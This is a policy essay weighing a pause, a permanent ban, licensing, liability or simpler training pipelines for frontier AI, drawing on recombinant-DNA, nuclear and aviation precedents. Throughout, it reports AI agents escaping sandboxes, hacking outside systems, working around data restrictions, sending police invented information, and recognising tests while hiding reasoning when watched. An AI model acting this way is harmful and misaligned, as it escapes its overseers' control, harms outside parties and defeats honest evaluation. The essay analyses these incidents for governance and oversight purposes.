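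The pause in the second part would end once this agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers could then resume under supervision, so the pause leads to restriction. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, makes the same division between a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The bill would mean abandoning frontier training if the next frontier model counts as superintelligence, and only interrupting it otherwise.

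### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training in 2026, though no law required it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company used the time to strengthen its isolated test environments and extend its monitoring. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued.

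*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer. Two incidents in late July led to the decision. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

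OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement OpenAI published in November, gives these dates. An agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In a separate decision in late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did badly on alignment tests. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning.

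No incident prompted the last halt. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if the safety work has not gone well enough by January.

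All of these were limited pauses, comparable to a utility shutting down a reactor to repair a valve rather than abandoning nuclear power. Each company chose what to stop, continued other research, and decided when to resume. The halts confirm that a developer can stop and restart frontier training without causing damage, as expected given that training runs are loosely coupled. They are weaker evidence that several competitors could stop together. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

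### Why a six-week delay changes so little

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how long Anthropic's latest six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, but thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect.

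The effect is small mainly because Anthropic does not stop its research. While the run waits, its staff can test new methods on smaller models, improve their reinforcement learning, use existing models to write code, and put the waiting chips to other uses. When pretraining begins in January, it can include whatever they have learned since November, so the later model may be a little better than the earlier one would have been. The main loss is the help that the new model would have given Anthropic's researchers during those six weeks.

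*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a more effective slowdown, in which computing power grows more slowly. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power. Under this assumption, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Postponing one run does not change how many chips a company has or how fast it buys more. The assumption is disputable because it rules out AI speeding up its own development through software alone.

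A shorter wait can have a larger effect if it comes at a different point. Anthropic has also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait would apply to every new model and interrupt the loop in which each model helps build the next.

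The group behind these estimates wants a much longer halt, but it does not dismiss every small step, since Lifland considers the 14-day rule worthwhile. Counting days also leaves out some of Anthropic's aims. If the company uses the six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft, the benefit could be large even though the model arrives only slightly later.

### Would a ban catch models already in use?

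*Reason* argued that the Sanders–Casar bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill's summary gives this some support, because it doesn't specify how many domains make a "broad range", and current models already match or exceed most people at programming, mathematics and many other tasks. The second definition is narrower, but the precursor traits are not, and OpenAI's agents have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

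A supporter could reply that a regulator should worry about a system that breaks into other companies' computers, whatever people call it, and that the agency would first try to remove the capability. Removing it may be difficult, since a model that can find and fix software flaws has much of the skill needed to exploit them. Limits on training avoid this problem because they apply only to new runs, but they also block harmless models. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using DeepSeek-R1, while a company that trained an equally large new model would break the law. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

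The objection also affects where a ban falls on Perrow's vertical axis. A ban that took away models already in use would deprive society of AI's current benefits as well as the improvements later models would bring, which would weaken the case for abandonment.

### Could anyone verify that training had stopped?

Nobody outside Anthropic can check its latest delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. The one piece of outside evidence is a securities filing from before Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company told investors it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. Because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk, the commentator believes Anthropic did change some part of its schedule.

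An enforced pause would need a rule that auditors can check. The simplest one in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would let companies use their computing power only to serve outside customers and make them leave the rest idle. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would confirm that the customers were real. A company could try to get around this by having an outside firm run its models to produce training data and then buying the data, so the proposal would forbid such purchases, as well as training on customers' data. These rules would not stop companies from generating and storing data before the pause, or their engineers from finding more efficient ways to run existing models during it.

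Verification between countries depends mostly on chips. They are expensive, frontier training needs thousands of them, and they come from what *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes as a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. Chips already sold are harder to control. Scher and colleagues do not think owners would volunteer all of them, or that remote monitoring is reliable yet, so intelligence agencies would have to find the chips and inspectors would at first need regular physical access. Inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use, which can be difficult with reinforcement learning because much of the computation involves running the model to attempt tasks.

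Research is the hardest part to verify because ideas leave less trace than data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that a treaty cannot ignore research, because progress would continue through data and algorithms if governments controlled only computing power. The plan from Scher and colleagues relies on the small number of people who can do this work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs. An unexplained improvement would suggest forbidden research. These measures might catch a large secret programme, but a handful of people working on theory would be much harder to detect.

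A treaty can work without perfect detection if a violator would need a long time to build anything dangerous. In nuclear arms control, the time a country would need to build a bomb after deciding to break its commitments is called breakout time, and *AI breakout time* proposes using the same measure to choose the limit for an AI pause. Under the MIRI draft, breakout could be quick because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues note that if countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to catch up. But people would then lose the use of present models too, so making the ban easier to enforce in this way would mean giving up much more.

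Abandonment is harder to verify than a short pause. During a two-year pause, inspectors would only have to find large data centres, which is manageable. If algorithms keep improving, inspectors in twenty years might have to find clusters no larger than a few home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. A permanent ban therefore depends much more than a pause on whether governments can hold back research.

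### What piles up during a pause

Critics of a pause also argue that developers would make up the lost time afterwards. Chips and better algorithms would accumulate during the pause, and the first models after it might be far stronger than the last ones before it. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the stock of chips doubled each year, after two years developers could train a model with the equivalent of 36 times as much computation. Without the pause, they would probably have trained several models in between, with a chance to notice problems in each. The pause could thus replace several moderate steps with one large step that engineers would understand less well.

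One reply is to stop algorithmic advances and chips from accumulating. Scher and colleagues would restrict algorithms research. For chips, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the US Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts safeguards. A drawback of such a halt is that people also need data centres to run existing models.

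Governments could also end a pause gradually, letting developers resume at the old scale but requiring permission for each increase, however many chips they had saved up. This answers much of the objection, provided that the limits do not collapse along with the pause. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof would rather have a cap that rises at an adjustable rate, set by governments, than a complete stop. This is because nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable, and a pause that ends before that period may leave developers with no more time in it, or even less.

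Stockpiling is less of a problem under abandonment than under a pause, because abandonment has no end date after which everyone may use what they have stored. It becomes a serious problem if abandonment fails. A country that broke a ban after twenty years would start with whatever chips and methods had accumulated by then, and it might have no competitor able to respond.

### What a supporter of abandonment must believe

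To justify a high enough rating on Perrow's horizontal axis, a supporter of abandonment must believe that frontier training could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear weapons. A danger like that of chemical plants would not be enough, since Perrow tolerated those. The supporter must also believe that the danger will last. If researchers learned to predict what a model picks up in training, or if developers could reliably contain the model, the rating would fall and restriction might be enough.

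In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws to slow development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because Amodei believes people can build AI safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland replies that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, and that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, but would resume slowly if China seemed determined to race. This is still not abandonment, because Lifland treats the danger as something that time and work can reduce.

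On the vertical axis, a supporter of abandonment must believe that society can manage indefinitely with present models and narrow ones. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth if companies built more data centres. The article discusses an AI Futures Project plan for the United States and China to pause for a couple of years. Its argument supports a pause of that length better than a permanent halt, because the loss grows with every model that people go without. The supporter must therefore think that even decades of lost medical and scientific progress would be acceptable.

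The supporter also needs an answer to the race argument. Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, the disagreement is about whether such a treaty is possible. If he wouldn't, he must think the benefits of stronger AI outweigh the remaining danger even without a race.

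## What would restricting it mean, and would licensing do it?

Restricting frontier training would let developers keep training stronger models, but only under conditions that someone outside the company sets and enforces. Licensing is the most direct way to do this. The frontier AI laws of the European Union, California and New York do not require a licence. The main American proposals would mostly let the government stop training rather than require developers to get permission first.

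Perrow would restrict shipping because society can hardly do without it but could make it much safer with considerable effort. He would restrict recombinant DNA because its benefits justify some risk, though less than people were taking. The shipping argument suits AI in general better than frontier training, because people could keep their present models if the next one never arrived. The DNA argument fits frontier training well. A stronger model could bring large benefits, and some of the risk developers took in 2026 gained them nothing. For example, OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in the test from which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

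### How biologists restricted recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg proposed to put DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium infected a laboratory worker, and Berg cancelled the experiment. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes what followed. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to put off the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and they complied voluntarily. The Asilomar conference of February 1975 kept the halt on those experiments but let others go ahead under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

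The guidelines banned six types of experiment and sorted the rest by hazard. The most hazardous permitted work needed a laboratory with air locks, shower rooms and equipment to decontaminate the air. For dangerous experiments, biologists also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that any that escaped would do little harm. Two of the bans have close counterparts in AI. One limited scale by prohibiting experiments with more than ten litres of culture, and the other prohibited the deliberate release of altered organisms.

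Biologists then tested whether the danger was real. They fed volunteers up to ten billion bacteria of the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, and all the bacteria died within days. In another study, two years of stool tests on 64 people who worked with the strain never detected it. The NIH also paid for a worst-case experiment, in which investigators deliberately tried to make a dangerous organism by putting a virus's DNA into the bacteria, then gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus alone. Critics pointed out that this combination was still a new route to infection, and that the strain could colonise people taking antibiotics. But most biologists were reassured, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines four times between 1978 and 1982. By the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any category of experiment.

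Congress never licensed the work. Public alarm grew after the guidelines appeared, and in 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opposed a Harvard laboratory for fear of what might "crawl out" of it. Members of Congress proposed sixteen bills in 1977. Edward Kennedy's, the leading Senate bill, would have created a commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine violators. None of the bills reached the floor, and Kennedy withdrew his support from his own. The NIH relied mainly on its control of research grants. So in the closest precedent for restricting frontier training, restriction worked without licensing.

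### Does the precedent fit?

Both cases began with specialists raising the alarm before any disaster had happened, and they feared an escape most. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the good outcome to biologists' ability to contain the worst plausible accident and to check their risk estimates by experiment. Neither was possible with nuclear reactors, and each is only partly possible with frontier training.

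Biologists could weaken the bacteria with little harm to their research, because they used the bacterium only to carry the DNA they wanted to study. An AI developer can't easily weaken a model in the same way, because much of what makes it dangerous outside the company, such as skill at finding flaws in software, is also what customers want from it.

Testing is also harder than it was with bacteria, which do not recognise an experiment. OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, according to Rodriguez in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Biologists also had more than thirty years of experience with one strain, whereas each frontier model is new.

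The biologists relaxed their rules because the results were reassuring. The accidents of 2026 have not been reassuring, so a regulator following the same procedure for AI would now be tightening the rules.

### What should trigger a licence?

A licensing law needs a trigger that a developer can check before training begins. The usual choice is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, which engineers estimate as

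*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 operations, or 1.2 × 10^26. This is twelve times the threshold in EU law, which is 10^25, and slightly above California's, which is 10^26.

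The estimate can mislead, partly because many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those count towards *N*. If the example model used 5 percent of its weights for each token, its training would take 6 × 10^24 operations and fall below both thresholds.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap. If the developer has the full model make 50 million attempts at coding tasks, each 20,000 tokens long, it generates a trillion tokens. Generating each token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, for a total of 8 × 10^24 operations. That is only 7 percent of the compute used in pretraining, but models practise tasks with tools in this kind of training, and they can learn to cheat or to probe the systems around them. California's law counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but it has no further threshold for a model that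 has already passed the first, so a licence would need a separate trigger for additional reinforcement learning.

Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less effective over time. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, developers will be able to match the example model while staying below California's threshold in about two months, and below the EU's in a little over two years. Training thresholds also don't count the computation used to run a finished model, although thousands of copies working together can do things that one copy can't.

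The alternatives to a computation threshold also have problems. A threshold based on revenue would miss a well-funded company that has sold nothing yet. One based on dangerous abilities is closer to what matters, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. A sensible law would probably use computation to decide who must apply for a license, then use tests of the model to decide what happens next.

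### From application to revocation

The developer of the example model would apply for a license before starting the run. The model would not exist yet, so the application could not include its test results. It would describe how the previous model had behaved, what the developer inferred from small trial runs, and how the company would isolate the new model and protect its weights. The application could persuade a regulator that the run itself was reasonably safe, but not that the finished model would be.

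The regulator could therefore grant permission in stages. A first licence might cover pretraining up to an agreed checkpoint. The developer would need further approval to let the model use tools, to use it inside the company, and finally to release it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same principle for releases, that a model should advance only when there is positive evidence that it is safe. It also recommends that the people who can halt the model be independent of those who want to ship it.

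Nuclear licensing shows how such evidence can go wrong. Morone and Woodhouse write that by the 1970s American regulators had stopped considering core melts when they licensed reactors, because they assumed other precautions would prevent melts. The regulators concentrated on improbable major failures, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and paid too little attention to stuck valves and operators' mistakes. An AI regulator might likewise test carefully for knowledge of biological weapons but overlook a shared software service that lets agents message one another.

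Regulators also have to decide how much safety is enough. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal for acceptable risk, but it had no sure way to tell whether a particular reactor met it. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty with less operating experience.

The licence could set conditions on how the developer isolates, monitors and paces its training, and inspectors would check that the company met them. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, though Mowshowitz reports that the companies have withheld some of that access, partly to protect trade secrets. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts Amodei's comparison of such evaluators with bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are backed by serious government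 penalties.

Revoking a training licence would be cheap compared with closing a power station. The example run would take about 67 million hours of H100 time at half the chip's top speed, which would cost about $130 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. If the run took 100 days, stopping it for a week would waste roughly $9 million in chip rental, and the developer could resume from the last checkpoint. The developer might lose more by falling behind its competitors. Revocation would still work after release if the model ran on the developer's own computers, but not if the developer had published the weights.

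### Which laws and proposals require permission?

The best-known early case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report on their work, and enforce compliance. For enforcement, they considered both an authority that could punish violations and a licence requirement for developing or deploying frontier models. Legislators have so far adopted reporting requirements and penalties, but not licensing.

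The EU's AI Act goes furthest of the laws now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but does not have to wait for approval. The Commission can fine developers and order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

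California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its fullest duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year, which must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a somewhat lower threshold than Perrow's 100 deaths. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

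*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind California's law. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives the state some means to check it. It is meant to produce the knowledge that later, stricter laws would need. The law is a weak restraint because the highest fine is $1 million per violation, less than 1 percent of the cost of the example run.

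*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories were asking for preparations, not for a slower pace now. That limited request helps explain why both Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta backed the statement.

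Amodei's plan of November 2026 is much more specific. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for dangers such as loss of control. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also wants the law to moderate the whole industry's pace.

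The most novel part is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much stronger model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland supports the government's power to block models but expects constant disputes over it, because nobody can yet assess the risks reliably. The AI Futures Project would put more emphasis on a cap on the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, which would not depend on anyone's judgement of a model's safety.

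A bill before Congress has some of the same elements. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, but developers would not need a licence themselves. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

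| Law or proposal | Status | Permission to train? | Permission to release? | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Proposal | Yes, in one version | Yes, in one version | Refuse or withdraw a licence |
| EU AI Act | In force | No | No | Fine the company, restrict or withdraw the model |
| California, SB 53 | In force | No | No | Fine the company |
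| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | No | Fine the company |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Open letter | No | No | Develop tools for later use |
| Frontier Act | Bill | No | No | Suspend development in an emergency |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | No, but risk assessment first | No, but official testing | Block training, internal use or release |

The difference between a licence and a power to block matters most when the evidence is unclear. The testers of Astra could not say whether it was safe. A licensing law would then have kept the model off the market until OpenAI produced better evidence, while Amodei's plan would have let OpenAI go ahead unless the government was prepared to find the risk unacceptable.

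The US government has already blocked models without a licensing law. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 the government invoked national security to stop the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both companies complied until it reversed the orders. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Congress may not provide one soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

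### Would the industry write its own rules?

A common objection to licensing is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it, often to keep out competitors. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that any slowdown should not feel like regulatory capture, according to ARY News. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, raised this objection to Amodei's November plan in comments that appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam expects the largest developers, which can afford "armies of lawyers", to write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about keeping the regulators honest.

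Compliance costs are not much of a barrier while the threshold is high, because a company that can spend $130 million on a training run can also pay for lawyers and tests. But if a regulator cut a threshold of that size to a third of its level each year to keep up with better algorithms, it would be regulating runs that cost about $15 million within two years. Compliance could then burden small companies and some universities. The regulator would have to choose between missing some dangerous models and making it harder for new competitors to enter.

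The waiting period would be an odd way to protect a market leader, since it burdens most the company with the strongest new model. Trump had dismissed the industry's calls for regulation in September for the opposite reason, writing that strong rules would drive its leaders into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

Dependence on the industry's experts is harder to avoid. A regulator needs people who understand frontier training, and most of them have worked for a developer or could earn far more by joining one. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Another writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. The people who advise on the rules, enforce them and must obey them come from a small group, though none of this shows that the report was biased.

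### Self-certification and drift

Capture implies that a company is pursuing its own advantage, but Barkett and colleagues worry about a problem that can arise even when everyone means well. In what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, people gradually come to accept an unsafe practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe flight made the damage look more acceptable, until engineers who opposed a launch were expected to prove that it was unsafe.

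Their example of failed oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. A software system called MCAS relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when the sensor was wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf had done much of the safety analysis. When FAA engineers raised concerns, FAA managers overruled them.

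Frontier AI companies likewise write their own safety policies, carry out many of the tests and decide whether the results are good enough. A licence that depended on these tests would add official approval but little independent checking. Companies can also loosen their policies under pressure. Rodriguez reports that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own, and worries that any company could game a mandatory risk report.

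Barkett and colleagues concede that they have not shown that AI companies are drifting, since researchers also resign and policies also change in companies that are learning. They suggest checking whether the changes are prompted by new information about safety, which would point to learning, or by competitors' moves, which would point to drift. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's 2025 clause responds to competitors, but the halts of 2026 mostly followed accidents or test results.

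Barkett and colleagues propose oversight that does not depend on the developer's money or cooperation. They recommend a confidential system for reporting mistakes and near misses, and an accident investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. Perrow described the aviation version of the reporting system (p. 168). The FAA's first attempt failed because pilots and controllers did not support it. It succeeded after NASA took over supervision, an outside contractor ran it, and people who reported their own mistakes received immunity in all but extreme cases. By the time of the book, it was collecting more than 4,000 reports a year.

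### Has regulation worked better than its reputation?

Morone and Woodhouse found "a surprisingly intelligent process" in how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They had expected to find that it regulated dangerous technologies badly. Regulators had tried to limit the damage from possible accidents, often assumed the worst, and tested risks where they could instead of waiting for a disaster to reveal them. They did not do so consistently, but no catastrophe had occurred in the United States.

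Morone and Woodhouse found even Three Mile Island partly reassuring. Perrow saw it as an accident that nobody could have understood as it unfolded, whereas they thought the reactor could survive a good deal of misunderstanding. The stuck valve went unnoticed for over two hours, but the fuel would have needed dozens of hours to melt through the reactor vessel and the floor beneath it. Operators had several independent ways to restore the water during that time.

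A clean record is also the kind of evidence that misled NASA. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that the United States might have been lucky, or that some of the harm had not yet appeared. Their count covers only the United States, so it leaves out Bhopal, although an American company's plant caused that disaster. Regulators have had little success with the greenhouse effect since they wrote.

Their work is still a good answer to the claim that regulators can do nothing useful until they understand a technology. Nobody fully understood reactors or altered bacteria when the rules began. Regulators limited the possible damage first and used the time to learn. For frontier training, this strategy depends on keeping models contained while people study them, and OpenAI's containment failed in July 2026. It also depends on the government's power to compel precautions, which the NIH had through its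 grants but present AI laws mostly don't provide.

### Liability

Governments can also restrict a dangerous activity by making companies pay for the harm they cause. An advantage of liability is that officials don't have to decide in advance which precautions are enough. The company decides, and a court reviews the decision if something goes wrong. Representative Ro Khanna has called for mandatory liability and criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Amodei would keep existing liability law alongside new regulation, and would not let a company escape liability merely because it had complied with the rules.

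Liability works best for accidents that a company can afford. Jarvis and colleagues valued a life at $7.9 million. At that value, an accident that killed 100,000 people would cost $790 billion, which would bankrupt almost any company. Once damages would bankrupt a developer, the threat of a larger bill doesn't make it more careful, and after an extinction nobody could sue. Liability is therefore a reasonable restriction for accidents of the size Perrow expected from chemical plants, but not for the larger ones that make people consider licensing.

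### What a supporter of restriction must believe

A supporter of restriction can accept a very high rating on Perrow's horizontal axis. Perrow ranked recombinant DNA with nuclear power for the number of people an accident might harm, and still recommended only restricting it. But the supporter must believe that containment, testing and a power to stop could lower the danger substantially, and that a regulator could tell whether they had done so. The second belief is harder to defend while testers cannot say whether a model is safe. The supporter must also think companies would not take enough of these precautions on their own. Otherwise, tolerating and improving the technology would be enough.

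On the vertical axis, the supporter must believe that stronger models offer enough to justify the risk that remains. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing AI could postpone cures for diseases and other large benefits, though they favour preparing to slow it. By Jones's reasoning, a modest delay sacrifices little. If the value of a lasting gain falls by 2 percent for each year of waiting, a licence that took three months to obtain would reduce that value by about half a percent. For a run that only just passes Jones's test, the licence would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 1 in 975 to 1 in 980. If the gain were ten times as large and the initial risk the same, the licence would have to cut the risk to about 1 in 1,026.

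That calculation leaves out rivals who need no licence. Amodei would hold China back by blocking its access to chips and data centres and by protecting American models from theft. But Freedom Bunker reports that he also says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. Anyone who supports licensing in one country must therefore believe either that the country's lead will outlast the delays or that its rivals will accept similar rules.

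## Could the training process be made simple and loose enough to tolerate?

Developers can remove many of the hidden connections around a model in training and add time between the steps. OpenAI and Anthropic began to do both in 2026. They have had much less success with the connections inside the weights, so the pipeline has become more loosely coupled, but the model itself is not much simpler. Perrow meant his third category, "improve", for systems that correct themselves to some degree and that people can improve with modest effort.

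### How air traffic control became simpler

Until the late 1950s, airline pilots in much of American airspace avoided other aircraft mainly by looking out for them. In June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Congress created a federal aviation agency two years later, and controllers came to direct airliners for almost the whole flight.

Perrow counted air traffic control as a success. Controllers reduce complexity by separating aircraft that don't need to be near each other. They assign routes and heights, and they keep small private planes away from jets near busy airports. They add slack by leaving several miles between aircraft. They also hold flights on the ground when the destination is crowded, because a plane can wait at the gate for hours without using up the fuel it would burn circling an airport.

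This worked because aircraft don't need to interact to fly. Controllers could keep an airliner from Boston away from one from Denver without making either flight less useful. Some interactions in frontier training are just as dispensable. For example, a model can practise programming without access to another company's servers. Other interactions produce the ability that developers want. Engineers train one set of weights on many subjects partly because what a model learns in one can help in another, but this sharing also lets a bad lesson spread.

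Six possible changes to frontier training stood as follows at the start of December 2026.

| Change | Effect in Perrow's terms | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet | Removes a path from the model to outsiders | OpenAI, in frontier training; Anthropic has restricted access in internal evaluations |
| Separate graders and test systems | Removes accidental proximity and some feedback | Partly |
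| Fewer changes at once | Leaves fewer interactions to search after a fault | Only in the form of small runs before large ones |
| Review at set stages | Adds delay | OpenAI, before staff use and before release |
| Wait before a new model helps with research | Adds delay between one model and the next | Anthropic, for 14 days |
| Smaller, modular models | Limits how far one fault can spread | Not for general frontier models |

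### Removing connections

OpenAI no longer gives its models live internet access during frontier training, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The models instead practise on a large stored collection of web pages, which they can use without affecting anyone else's systems (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*). This is the clearest simplification of the year because it removes the kind of connection through which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July.

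Anthropic took a step in the same direction after finding that its Claude models had misused real websites. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, which ended up as spam. The harm was minimal, but according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, Anthropic expanded its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline.

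Neither company has physically separated its data centres from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, points out that this would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and questions whether the extra security would justify the cost. OpenAI instead had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists communication between supposedly isolated tasks among the weaknesses they found. Barriers of this kind need continual testing to make sure that the connections they removed stay closed.

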